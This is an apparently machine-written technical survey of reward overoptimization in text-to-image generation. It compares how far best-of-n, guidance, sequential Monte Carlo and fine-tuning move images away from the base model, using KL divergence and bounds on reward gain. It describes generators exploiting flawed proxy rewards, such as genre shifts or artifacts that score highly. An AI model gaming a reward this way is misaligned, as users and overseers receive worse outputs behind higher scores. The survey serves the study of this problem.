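# Reward overoptimization in image generation: measuring and comparing the divergence of best-of-n search, guidance and fine-tuning

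## Background: image rewards, ways to raise them, and divergence from the base model

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers who want to improve its pictures need a way to judge them, and because human judges are slow and expensive, many use an automatic score. This score is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for true image quality but matches it only in part. Overoptimization, also called reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward past the point where true quality stops improving or starts to fall. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical result as implausible or low-quality images with high scores.

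Search, guidance and fine-tuning can all raise a reward, but they also move the output away from that of the base model, which is the generator before any of these methods is applied. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so it can be used to compare all three methods on the same scale.

### Generators as probability distributions

Most current image generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow models. Training a diffusion model means adding noise to real images in small steps and fitting a neural network to undo the steps. To make a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, typically a few dozen times. Latent diffusion models do this in a compressed space and decode the result into pixels at the end. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) credits them with making text-to-image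 generation more practical. In a flow model, the network predicts a velocity, which is how fast and in what direction a noisy picture should change, and the sampler follows it from noise to image.

A deterministic sampler solves an ordinary differential equation, so the starting noise fixes the final image. A noisy sampler adds fresh randomness at each step, so the same starting noise can lead to many images. Flow models normally use a deterministic sampler. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) converts it into a noisy one with the same distribution of images at every stage of denoising, because reinforcement learning needs varied attempts to compare.

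For a fixed prompt, either kind of sampler defines a probability distribution over images, written p_base below for the base model. Drawing an image from this distribution is easy, but computing the probability density of a given image is much harder, which causes much of the difficulty in measuring divergence. Kim, Kim and Park (2025) point out in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models Without Reward Over-Optimization* that it requires solving a differential equation separately for each image.

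### Proxy rewards

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are all trained on people's preferences among images made for the same prompt. In the usual model of such preferences, the probability that a person prefers image A to image B is 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the score. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and scores from different reward models can't be compared directly.

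*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) trained PickScore on 583,747 examples from users of a public web app. PickScore encodes the prompt and the image with a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a model that maps text and images to vectors in a shared space. The score is the inner product of the two vectors times a constant. On held-out examples, PickScore predicted the users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for human annotators and 56.8% for random guessing. The annotators were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the user had in mind, so the comparison somewhat favors the model. PickScore sometimes favored a prettier image over one more faithful to the prompt.

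HPSv2 has the same design. For *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), Wu, Hao and colleagues had 57 contractors rank images from nine generators along with real photographs. The score is the CLIP similarity times 100, and the generators they tested average between about 23 and 28. Small differences matter on this scale. For example, Stable Diffusion 2.0 beat version 1.4 by about 0.2 points on animation prompts. The limitations Wu and colleagues list include the small pool of annotators and neglected subjects such as logos. *HPSv3* (2025) presents a successor.

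ImageReward (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also takes the prompt and the image, but it uses BLIP, another vision-language model, and outputs an unbounded number. It overfitted quickly to its 137,000 expert comparisons, and Xu and colleagues froze part of the network to limit this.

The LAION aesthetic score does not depend on the prompt. It comes from a small network that the non-profit LAION trained to predict, from an image's CLIP vector, how people would rate the image from 1 to 10. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced about 60% of the training images to an online photography contest. They then scored 81,444 artworks. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes made up 39% of the collection and 73% of the works scoring 6.5 or more, while none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. A generator can therefore raise its score by changing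 a picture's genre, regardless of the prompt. *ReNO* (2024) suggests that a score independent of the prompt may be easier to exploit.

Object-detection rewards check whether an image contains what the prompt requested. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) ran a detector on images generated from simple prompts and marked each image correct or incorrect based on whether the number, color and position of the objects matched the prompt. These verdicts agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, and annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time. Overlapping objects, objects with holes and clip art misled the detector. Flow-GRPO gives partial credit during training. In counting tasks, its reward is one minus the relative error in the number of objects.

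GenEval has also become less reliable over time. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that GenEval departs from human judgment by up to 17.7% for current models. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had failed and accepted 190 of them. This also suggests that GenEval is unreliable, although the audit relies on another model's judgment.

The accuracy of preference scores depends heavily on how different the images are. On the HPSv2 test set, which mixes generators of very unequal quality, HPSv2 reaches 83.3%, PickScore 79.8% and even the aesthetic score 76.8%. On the ImageReward test set, where every image comes from Stable Diffusion, they reach only 65.7%, 62.9% and 57.4%. Best-of-n resembles the second test more closely, since it compares images from one model for one prompt. Fine-tuning may produce images unlike any that the raters judged, and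 for those neither test set is a safe guide to accuracy.

Image rewards are particularly weak at detecting structural faults. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible artifacts, and counted how often each reward scored the clean image higher, with ties counted as half. The aesthetic score did worse than chance. Grounding DINO, the detector they tested, gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

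| Proxy reward | Input | Values in published results | Favors the clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | Image | About 5.5 to 8 (Kim and colleagues) | 42% |
| PickScore | Prompt and image | About 0.22 to 0.26 (Kim and colleagues); some papers multiply by 100 | Not in the test |
| HPSv2 | Prompt and image | About 23 to 28 (Wu and colleagues); some papers divide by 100 | 53% |
| ImageReward | Prompt and image | Generator averages of −1.24 to 0.26 (Xu and colleagues) | 68% |
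| Object detector | Prompt and image | 0 to 1 | 58% |

A common safeguard is a held-out reward, a score that the optimization does not use. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), for instance, combined HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward to check models trained on PickScore or GenEval. The safeguard is weaker when the held-out score and the optimized one share the same faults, as PickScore and HPSv2 may, since both are fine-tuned versions of CLIP.

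### How each method raises a reward

Best-of-n draws n independent images for a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It leaves the weights and the sampler unchanged. Xu and colleagues, for example, selected the top image out of 64.

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) selects among images during denoising. The sampler runs several images, called particles, in parallel, predicts the reward each will reach, and repeatedly copies the promising ones and drops the others. The prediction uses an estimate of the finished image, which is poor while the noise is strong, so Kim and colleagues gradually increase the reward's influence.

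Gradient guidance uses the same estimate of the finished image. At each denoising step, it computes the gradient of the predicted reward with respect to the current noisy image and adds a multiple of that gradient to the step. The model's weights stay fixed. Errors in the estimate limit how much guidance can raise the reward.

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In Flow-GRPO, the model generates a group of images for each prompt. The update then makes the denoising steps that produced images with above-average rewards more probable, and those that produced images with below-average rewards less probable. It uses only the reward's value, not its gradient, so a detector's output can serve as the reward.

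Reward backpropagation also changes the weights. It differentiates the reward through the sampling steps, as in DRaFT and AlignProp. ReFL, an early version by Xu and colleagues, stops sampling at a random step late in denoising, scores the predicted image and passes the gradient back through a single step. The reward must be differentiable, so a simple correct-or-incorrect score cannot be used.

### KL divergence

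The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a new distribution p from the base distribution is the average log-ratio of their densities over samples from p:

KL(p‖p_base) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/p_base(x)]

For continuous images an integral replaces the sum. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose that for the prompt "a harbor" the base model produces daylight scenes 90% of the time and sunsets 10% of the time, and a method changes this to half and half. The divergence from the base model is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. If the new model produced only sunsets, the divergence would be ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 nats, and if it produced only daylight scenes, about 0.11 nats. The order of the two distributions matters, because averaging over the base model's samples instead of the new model's gives 0.37 nats in the half-and-half case. The divergence is infinite if the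 new model produces something to which the base model assigns zero probability.

### The reward-tilted distribution

Maximizing expected reward alone places no limit on how far the output may move. The KL-regularized objective subtracts a charge for the distance:

E_p[r(x)] − α KL(p‖p_base)

The constant α sets the price of divergence. The distribution that maximizes the objective is the reward-tilted distribution,

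p*(x) = p_base(x) exp(r(x)/α) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Solving the second formula for r(x) and substituting it into the objective gives α ln Z − α KL(p‖p*). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is zero when p equals p* and negative otherwise. It follows that no other distribution with the same KL divergence from the base model has a higher expected reward, because such a distribution would score higher on the objective.

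In the harbor example, suppose a sunset earns a reward of 1 and daylight earns 0. With α ≈ 0.46, the factor exp(1/α) is about 9, which raises the weight of sunsets from 0.1 to 0.9 and yields the half-and-half mixture. If sunsets are divided into red and pink, each with a base probability of 5%, the tilted distribution gives 25% to each, and its divergence from the base model is still 0.51 nats. A model that paints red sunsets half the time and never pink ones earns the same reward, but its divergence is 0.86 nats. The extra 0.35 nats come from the lost variety.

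Methods differ in how closely they approach this ideal. Kim and colleagues argue that fine-tuning with a KL penalty tends to settle on some high-reward regions and miss others, as in the red-sunset case. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) shows that a softened best-of-n, which picks one of n samples with probability proportional to exp(r/α), converges to the tilted distribution as n grows if the reward is bounded. Ordinary best-of-n is the limit of that rule as α goes to zero.

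### Divergence between paths and between images

Since the density of a finished image is hard to compute, researchers often compare whole denoising trajectories. Path divergence is the KL divergence between the new method's distribution of trajectories and the base model's. For a noisy sampler, it can be computed step by step. If both models add Gaussian noise of variance σ² at a step, and their networks predict means μ_new and μ_base, that step contributes ‖μ_new − μ_base‖²/(2σ²). When both start from the same noise distribution, the path divergence is the sum of these terms, averaged over the new model's trajectories.

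This sum, the path divergence, is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the finished images. The bound follows from the data processing inequality: applying the same operation to samples from two distributions can never increase the KL divergence between them. For instance, merging red and pink sunsets into a single category, "sunsets", lowers the 0.86 nats above to 0.51. In image generation, the operation discards every state in a trajectory except the finished image.

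The bound can be loose. A fine-tuned model might produce exactly the same distribution of images as the base model by different paths, in which case the image divergence is zero but the path divergence is positive. The bound also depends on the noise level, because σ² is in the denominator. It is uninformative for a deterministic sampler, because two models that send the same starting noise along different paths have infinite path divergence, however similar their images are.

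### KL divergence as a measure of optimization

KL divergence is useful for comparing optimization methods because it depends only on the two output distributions. It therefore applies to both search and fine-tuning, and the reward's arbitrary units don't affect it. The tilted distribution gives the theoretical best reward for each amount of divergence. For best-of-n, the number of samples alone determines an upper bound on the divergence. Studies of overoptimization in language models commonly plot reward against KL divergence.

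KL divergence does not measure image quality. In the harbor example, a move toward well-drawn sunsets adds exactly as much divergence as a move toward badly drawn ones of the same base probability. Visible damage can also add very little. If the base model produces a malformed hand in one image out of a thousand and the new model in one out of a hundred, the divergence from that change alone is about 0.014 nats. Shifting every pixel by an amount too small to see can produce an enormous divergence, because KL depends on how probable the images are and not on how similar they look. Some divergence is also intended, and Liu, Shao and colleagues warn that a KL penalty can be restrictive enough to hold back real improvement. Two methods with the same KL divergence may therefore produce images of quite different quality, and comparing that quality requires human judges or a held-out reward.

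## Computing the KL divergence of best-of-n selection

Among the methods for raising an image reward, best-of-n has the easiest KL divergence to compute, because a short formula gives it from n alone. The formula is convenient for images because it requires no image density or access to the model's weights. By contrast, *CoDe* (2025), which compares guidance methods by reward and divergence, treats KL divergence in high-dimensional image spaces as intractable and instead reports the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart the feature statistics of two sets of images are.

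### Deriving the formula

For a given prompt, we can replace each image's score with its quantile u, the share of the base model's images for that prompt that score no higher. An image with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of them. If scores never tie, the quantile of a random base image is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The replacement preserves the ranking, so best-of-n picks the same image. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) describes this mapping as a standard assumption in the theory of alignment.

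The winner's quantile is at most u only if all n candidates have quantiles of at most u. The draws are independent, so the probability of this is uⁿ, and the winner's quantile has the density n·u^(n−1). The base model's quantile has density 1 everywhere. Among images with the same quantile, selection has no preference. It therefore multiplies the density of every image by a factor that depends only on u:

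p_n(x) = p_base(x) · n·u(x)^(n−1)

With n = 16, the factor is 16 at the top of the ranking, 3.3 at u = 0.9 and about 0.0005 at the median. Selection therefore makes images above roughly the 83rd percentile more common and all others rarer.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) ln[n·u^(n−1)] du = ln n + (n−1) ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) ln u du

The function uⁿ ln u − uⁿ/n has the derivative n·u^(n−1) ln u. It equals −1/n at u = 1 and tends to 0 as u approaches 0, so the last integral is −1/n. This leaves

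KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains the size of the result intuitively by noting that best-of-n is roughly like taking the top 1/n of the distribution. Keeping only the top 1/n would give a KL divergence of exactly ln n nats. The divergence of best-of-n is up to one nat lower because the winner can come from outside the top 1/n. With n = 16, this happens in 36% of runs.

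| n | KL divergence (nats) | Average quantile of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 99.9999% |

The selected image's average quantile is n/(n+1). This is also the win rate, the probability that it outscores a fresh image from the base model.

Once n is large, each doubling of n adds only about 0.69 nats, so reaching a large divergence takes many samples. In OpenAI's language-model work, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true performance began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same divergence.

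In this formula, the KL divergence depends only on n, not on the reward. Choosing the image file with the largest checksum out of 16 gives the same 1.84 nats as choosing the one with the highest PickScore, even though selecting by checksum makes no difference a viewer could notice.

For best-of-n, the path divergence also equals the image divergence, because selection reweights whole denoising trajectories of the base model and the weight depends only on the finished image. This equality holds even for a deterministic sampler, for which a fine-tuned model's path divergence would normally be infinite.

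### Ties, and why the formula is an upper bound

OpenAI stated that the formula is exact if no single score has positive probability. Later papers on language models often used it without checking this condition. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the KL divergence.

In their counterexample, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a fair coin, and the reward is the output itself. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The divergence is ln 2 minus the entropy of a coin with that probability, so it cannot exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. At n = 4 the true value is 0.46 nats and the formula gives 0.64. At n = 16 the true value is 0.69 and the formula gives 1.84. As n increases further, the formula's value keeps growing, but the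 true value stays at about 0.69.

The proof gives each possible output an interval of quantiles from a to b, whose length is the output's base probability. Best-of-n returns that output with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. The formula treats every point in the interval as a separate output. Merging the points into one output can only lower the KL divergence, as merging red and pink sunsets did in the harbor example.

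The merging matters more when base samples coincide more often. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two base samples are the same. When the output with the highest reward has base probability ε and nε is large, the error grows at least like ln(nε). In their calculations with L equally likely outputs, the true divergence leveled off at around n = L. With the language model Gemma 2, the formula was already loose at n ≈ 20 for the prompt "What is the capital of France?", because the model gives few different answers.

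Beirami and colleagues assumed a finite set of outputs, each with its own reward. Images satisfy neither condition in practice, because the sampler works with effectively continuous values and many different images can share a score. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, removed both restrictions. The proof assumes only that selected images with a given score have the same distribution as base images with that score, which is true when ties are broken at random. Drawing a score from the selected distribution, and then a base image with that score, therefore gives the same distribution as selection. By the data processing inequality, the divergence between the image distributions is no larger than the divergence between the score distributions.

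The reverse inequality also holds because the score is computed from the image, so the two divergences are equal. For continuous scores, both equal ln n − (n−1)/n. PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic score all output nearly continuous numbers, so the formula is exact for practical purposes. It becomes a loose upper bound if the scores are rounded to a few levels, or if the judge gives the same image different scores on different occasions. In the second case, part of the selection acts on the judge's randomness rather than on the image.

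Object detectors that return only a correct-or-incorrect verdict are the main case where the formula fails for images. If a detector gives 1 to a sunset and 0 to daylight, and 10% of the base model's images are sunsets, best-of-7 returns a sunset with probability 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. Its divergence is 0.56 nats, about half of the 1.09 that the formula gives, and it cannot exceed ln 10 ≈ 2.30 for any n. With only two possible scores, best-of-n also exactly matches a reward-tilted distribution, since both raise the weight of all sunsets by the same factor.

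For any score with a limited number of levels, the exact divergence follows from the base model's score frequencies:

KL = Σ_s (F_sⁿ − G_sⁿ) ln[(F_sⁿ − G_sⁿ)/p_s]

Here p_s is the share of base images with score s, F_s is the share with score s or lower, and G_s is the share strictly below s. These shares differ between prompts, so the divergence should be computed for each prompt and then averaged. A prompt whose base images all pass adds no divergence, however large n is. If a continuous score such as PickScore breaks the ties, the original formula applies again.

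Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator for cases where listing every output is impractical. It uses only ε, the base probability of the output that best-of-n actually selected:

d_n(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ [ln n + (n−1) ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)ⁿ] ln{[1 − (1−ε)ⁿ]/ε}

The estimator treats the selected output as a single block at the top of the ranking and everything below it as continuous. The estimate is its average over several runs. For the coin, it gives 0.50 nats at n = 4, against a true value of 0.46, and it matches the true value of 0.69 at n = 16. The result always lies between zero and the value from the simple formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average never falls below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but found no exception in tens of thousands of random numerical tests. For a language model, ε can be computed directly. For images, the share of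 base images that have the winning score can replace ε.

A related method is to regenerate an image until it passes a test. If a share w of base images passes, the KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/w) nats, and the method takes 1/w draws on average. Beirami and colleagues show that one can estimate this divergence without knowing w. If the first success comes on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) is an unbiased estimate, taken as 0 when M = 1. For a continuous score and a fixed threshold, this method has a slightly lower win rate against the base model than best-of-n at the same divergence. At 1.84 nats, it wins 92.0% of the time, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16.

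### A cap on how common a defect can become

The density factor n·u^(n−1) is at most n, so best-of-n never multiplies an image's density by more than n, however bad the reward is. A simpler argument gives the same bound and also covers ties. The selected image is one of the n candidates, so the probability that it is in any given set of images is at most the sum of the candidates' probabilities of being in that set, which is n times the base probability.

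For a defect such as a malformed hand, there is a sharper limit. If the defect appears in a share q of base images, the winner can have it only if at least one candidate does. The probability of that is

1 − (1−q)ⁿ.

With q = 1%, the limit is 3.9% for n = 4 and 14.9% for n = 16. Selection reaches this limit only if the reward ranks every defective image above every clean one. The share of defective images stays at 1% if the reward does not depend on the defect, and falls if the reward penalizes it.

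The limit loosens as n grows, reaching 47.4% for the same defect at n = 64 and 92.4% at n = 256. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) shows images selected by five reward models at n = 16, 64 and 256. With BLIP-2 as the reward, the chosen images got worse as n increased. Some of ImageReward's choices showed objects that were only partly visible, and some of CLIP's looked less realistic at higher n. These are selected examples without a count of defects, but they are consistent with a limit that is strict at n = 16 and very loose at n = 256.

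KL divergence alone gives much weaker protection. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 nats, but another distribution with the same divergence, possibly that of a fine-tuned model, could show the 1% defect in 55% of its images. This is because KL limits only the average log-ratio, while best-of-n also limits the largest one. Mroueh's bounds for other divergences include this case. The Rényi divergence gives more weight to large ratios as its order increases, and for best-of-n it tends to ln n.

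The same cap limits what selection can achieve. If the base model draws a requested scene correctly once in a thousand attempts, best-of-16 returns a correct image at most 1.6% of the time, even with a perfect reward. Selection also cannot return an image that the base model never produces.

### A ceiling on the reward gain

Divergence also limits how far the average reward can rise, for any method. The largest value of the KL-regularized objective is α ln Z, so no distribution can exceed it. If μ is the base model's average reward, this gives, for every positive α,

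gain ≤ α·KL + α ln E_base[exp((r−μ)/α)].

A reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if the last term is at most σ²/(2α) for every α. Roughly, this means that very high scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain is then at most α·KL + σ²/(2α). This expression is smallest at α = σ/√(2·KL), where it gives

gain ≤ σ√(2·KL).

Mroueh derives this ceiling for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof along the lines above. A better algorithm can't exceed the ceiling, because the argument depends only on the base model's scores and the divergence.

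If the base scores are exactly normal, the reward-tilted distribution reaches the ceiling, raising the average score by σ²/α with a KL divergence of σ²/(2α²) nats. Best-of-n falls somewhat short of this ceiling. Its gain is the expected maximum of n normal draws, which *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates up to n = 200 and approximates for larger n.

| n | Gain of best-of-n | Ceiling at the same KL | KL of best-of-n (nats) | Lowest KL for that gain (nats) |
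|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 1.77σ | 1.92σ | 1.84 | 1.56 |
| 64 | 2.34σ | 2.52σ | 3.17 | 2.75 |
| 256 | 2.83σ | 3.02σ | 4.55 | 4.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ | 5.91 | 5.25 |

Best-of-n thus achieves 91 to 94% of the possible gain over this range. The last two columns compare divergences at equal reward gain, where best-of-16 uses 0.28 nats more than necessary. A fine-tuned model that reaches a gain of 1.77σ with less than 1.84 nats would be more efficient than best-of-n. A reported divergence below 1.56 nats at that gain would suggest an error in the divergence estimate or non-normal scores.

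The shortfall nearly disappears when the gain is measured in quantiles instead of raw scores. Best-of-4 reaches an average quantile of 80% at a KL divergence of 0.636 nats, and the minimum for that average is 0.617. From n = 16 onward, the gap is below 0.002 nats. Khalaf and colleagues reduce the remaining loss by making the number of candidates random, one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. Their method stays within 0.007 nats of the optimum at every setting. Claims that best-of-n is almost optimal are therefore accurate for win rates but slightly overstated for raw scores.

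Here, σ is the spread of scores among images for a single prompt. Pooling images from many prompts usually gives a larger spread, because some prompts score higher than others whatever the image. Best-of-n cannot exploit those differences between prompts, so using the pooled spread would overstate the ceiling. For a detector score between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5, and the ceiling becomes √(KL/2). Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) obtain the same bound from the range of the reward in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*.

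Scores with heavier tails than a normal distribution can exceed the ceiling. If scores follow an exponential distribution with standard deviation σ, best-of-16 gains 2.38σ, well above the ceiling of 1.92σ, and best-of-1,000 gains 6.49σ. For a class of distributions between the normal and the exponential, Mroueh proves a looser ceiling with an extra term proportional to KL. Anyone using the σ√(2·KL) bound should therefore first check the upper tail of the base scores.

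Heavy tails matter most when they come from errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward despite a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. If the error is light-tailed, relaxing the penalty leads to arbitrarily high true utility. The theorem applies to reinforcement learning, not best-of-n, whose density cap holds regardless of the tails.

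The ceiling applies to true quality as well as the proxy, if true quality is also sub-Gaussian. Mroueh's inequality limits changes in both directions, so best-of-16 cannot lower average quality by more than 1.92 times quality's own σ. This guarantee is weak, because a fall that large would be a disaster. The inequality also does not determine where the true change lies between the two limits. That depends on how well the proxy agrees with human judgment among the highest-scoring images.

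Aouad and colleagues add a second ceiling on the true gain, set by the amount of preference data. In their model, the gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and p is the probability that a given response is relevant to the prompt. Once the KL divergence passes ln(1 + 2pM), further optimization cannot raise the limit on true quality. The model is deliberately simple in giving every response an independent reward, so a comparison provides no information about other responses. Still, a √(log M) curve fitted their experiments with an R² of 97 to 99%. Those experiments used language models, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, so the constants do not carry over to images.

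The actual gain is easy to measure without assuming any distribution. OpenAI describes a method that reuses one pool of N base images for every n up to N. It sorts the pool by proxy reward, with rank 1 the lowest. The image of rank k is the best of a random subset of size n with probability C(k−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The sum of the images' held-out rewards, weighted by these probabilities, estimates the average held-out reward under best-of-n. A pool of 64 images per prompt gives estimates for every n from 1 to 64, although the estimate at n = 64 uses only one selected image per prompt.

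### Searches whose candidates are not independent

Every best-of-n result above assumes n independent draws from the base model. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares three searches over the sampler's noise. Only random search, which is best-of-n over separate starting noises, meets this assumption.

Ma and colleagues' zero-order search starts from one random noise, called the pivot, and tries several noises at a fixed distance from it. The noise that gives the highest-scoring image becomes the new pivot, and the process repeats. They designed these small steps to reduce verifier hacking, their term for overfitting to the scorer. From the second round on, the candidates surround a noise that was already selected for its score, so they no longer come from the base distribution.

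For a search that runs in rounds, inserting the total number of images into the formula can give far too low a value. Ten rounds of four neighbors produce 40 images, for which the formula gives 2.71 nats and a density cap of 40. But each round can multiply the density of a result by up to 4, so ten rounds can multiply it by up to 4¹⁰, or about a million. This larger cap holds only if moving to a random neighbor, without selection, leaves the noise distribution unchanged. Steps of a fixed length in an arbitrary direction do not guarantee that, because they tend to increase the overall size of the noise.

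Dependence can also make the formula's value too high. If all the neighbors in a round yield nearly the same picture, choosing among them changes little, and if the candidates are identical, it changes nothing. But the formula is not an upper bound for a single round of dependent candidates. For example, exactly one draw could always land in each of n equal parts of the ranking, while each draw on its own still follows the base distribution. The winner would then always come from the top 1/n, and the divergence would be ln n nats instead of ln n − (n−1)/n.

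Ma and colleagues' search over paths adds fresh noise to partly denoised images and continues from the best results, so its candidates also depend on earlier choices. The same is true of sequential Monte Carlo, which repeats selection during denoising. In *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) pull all the other images toward the current best one at intermediate steps. Despite the method's name, the finished images are neither independent nor samples from the base model, so the divergence can't be reliably computed from the number of images.

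## Estimating the divergence of sequential Monte Carlo

Two calculations can replace the best-of-n formula, which does not apply to sequential Monte Carlo (SMC). One gives the divergence of the reward-tilted distribution, which SMC approaches as the number of particles grows. The other gives an upper bound on the divergence of a run with a finite number of particles. The two results can differ by tens of nats.

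### One run, step by step

The simplest version of sequential Monte Carlo leaves the base model's denoising steps unchanged. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests FK-Steering, a method of this kind, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In that test, FK-Steering takes 100 denoising steps and resamples after steps 20, 40, 60, 80 and 99.

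A run starts with N particles of pure noise and moves each one forward by ordinary noisy denoising steps. Each new state is drawn from a distribution called the proposal, which here is the base model. At a resampling stage, the network predicts every particle's finished image and the reward model scores the predictions. In a common version, each particle's weight is exp(Δ/α), where Δ is the change in predicted reward since the previous stage, or the whole predicted reward at the first stage. The sampler then draws N parents with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. SMC needs a noisy sampler because copies of the same parent come to differ only through the noise added in later steps.

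The changes in predicted reward add up to the reward of the finished image, so the weights along a particle's history multiply to exp(r/α), the factor that defines the reward-tilted distribution. Errors in early predictions cancel in this product, but they still matter when there are few particles, because the sampler cannot recover a promising particle that it dropped early.

### The divergence of the tilted distribution

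The log-ratio of the tilted density to the base density is r(x)/α − ln Z. Averaging it over the tilted distribution gives

KL = E[r]/α − ln Z,

where E[r] is the average reward under the tilted distribution. In the harbor example, with α ≈ 0.46, E[r] is 0.5 and Z is 1.8, which gives 0.51 nats as before.

The scores of N base images for the prompt are enough for an estimate. Each image gets the weight exp(r/α), and the average weight estimates Z. Dividing each weight by the sum of all weights gives a normalized weight W, and the sum of W·r estimates E[r]. Substituting both into the formula leaves

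KL ≈ Σ W ln(N·W).

The same pool of N images serves every value of α. The estimate ranges from zero, when all the weights are equal, to ln N, when one image carries all the weight. With 64 images, the estimate therefore cannot exceed 4.16 nats, however far the tilted distribution is from the base model.

The effective sample size, 1/ΣW², measures how many images effectively contribute. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the contributing share of a large pool is exp(−σ²/α²), which shrinks very quickly as α falls.

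| α | KL of the tilted distribution (nats) | Contributing share of the pool | Base images for an effective sample size of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 37% | 270 |
| σ/2 | 2.0 | 1.8% | 5,500 |
| σ/3 | 4.5 | 0.012% | 810,000 |
| σ/4 | 8.0 | 0.00001% | 890 million |

A low effective sample size shows that the estimate has failed, but the estimate can also fail when the effective sample size is high, because the pool may contain none of the rare images that dominate the tilted distribution.

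Published settings are far outside the table's range. Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS), the SMC method of Kim and colleagues, uses α = 0.01 for the aesthetic score and 0.0001 for PickScore. At these values, an extra 0.1 aesthetic points or 0.001 of PickScore multiplies an image's density by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the scores for a prompt were normal with a standard deviation of only 0.1 aesthetic points, the tilted distribution would be 50 nats from the base model. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) cites the general result that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the KL divergence. For 50 nats, that would mean about 5 × 10²¹ base images. Kim and colleagues choose α to bring the strength of the reward gradient within a factor of five of ordinary classifier guidance, not to meet a KL budget.

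For strong optimization, a series of runs at different strengths gives a better estimate than a single pool. Suppose R(b) is the average reward of samples from the tilted distribution with 1/α = b. The derivative of ln Z with respect to b is R(b), so

KL = b·R(b) − ∫₀ᵇ R(s) ds.

On a plot of average reward against 1/α, the divergence is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the curve's final height. Each point must come from a run that accurately samples the tilted distribution for that α, so sampling errors cause errors in the estimate.

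The form of some rewards limits the divergence. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) steers generation away from unwanted content by running DAS with the reward ln(1 − g), where g lies between 0 and 1. At a strength of one, tilting multiplies each image's density by (1 − g)/Z, where Z is the average of 1 − g over base images. This factor is never more than 1/Z, so the divergence is at most ln(1/Z) nats. If Z is 0.8, for example, the limit is 0.22 nats.

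### What a finite number of particles can reach

When sequential Monte Carlo draws its proposals from the base model, the density cap of best-of-n applies at every resampling. After the first resampling, a particle's history has at most N times its base density, and denoising with the base model leaves this factor unchanged. At the second resampling, each new particle copies one of N candidates that already have up to N times the base density, so the cap rises to N². After k resamplings the cap is Nᵏ, so the KL divergence from the base model is at most k·ln N nats.

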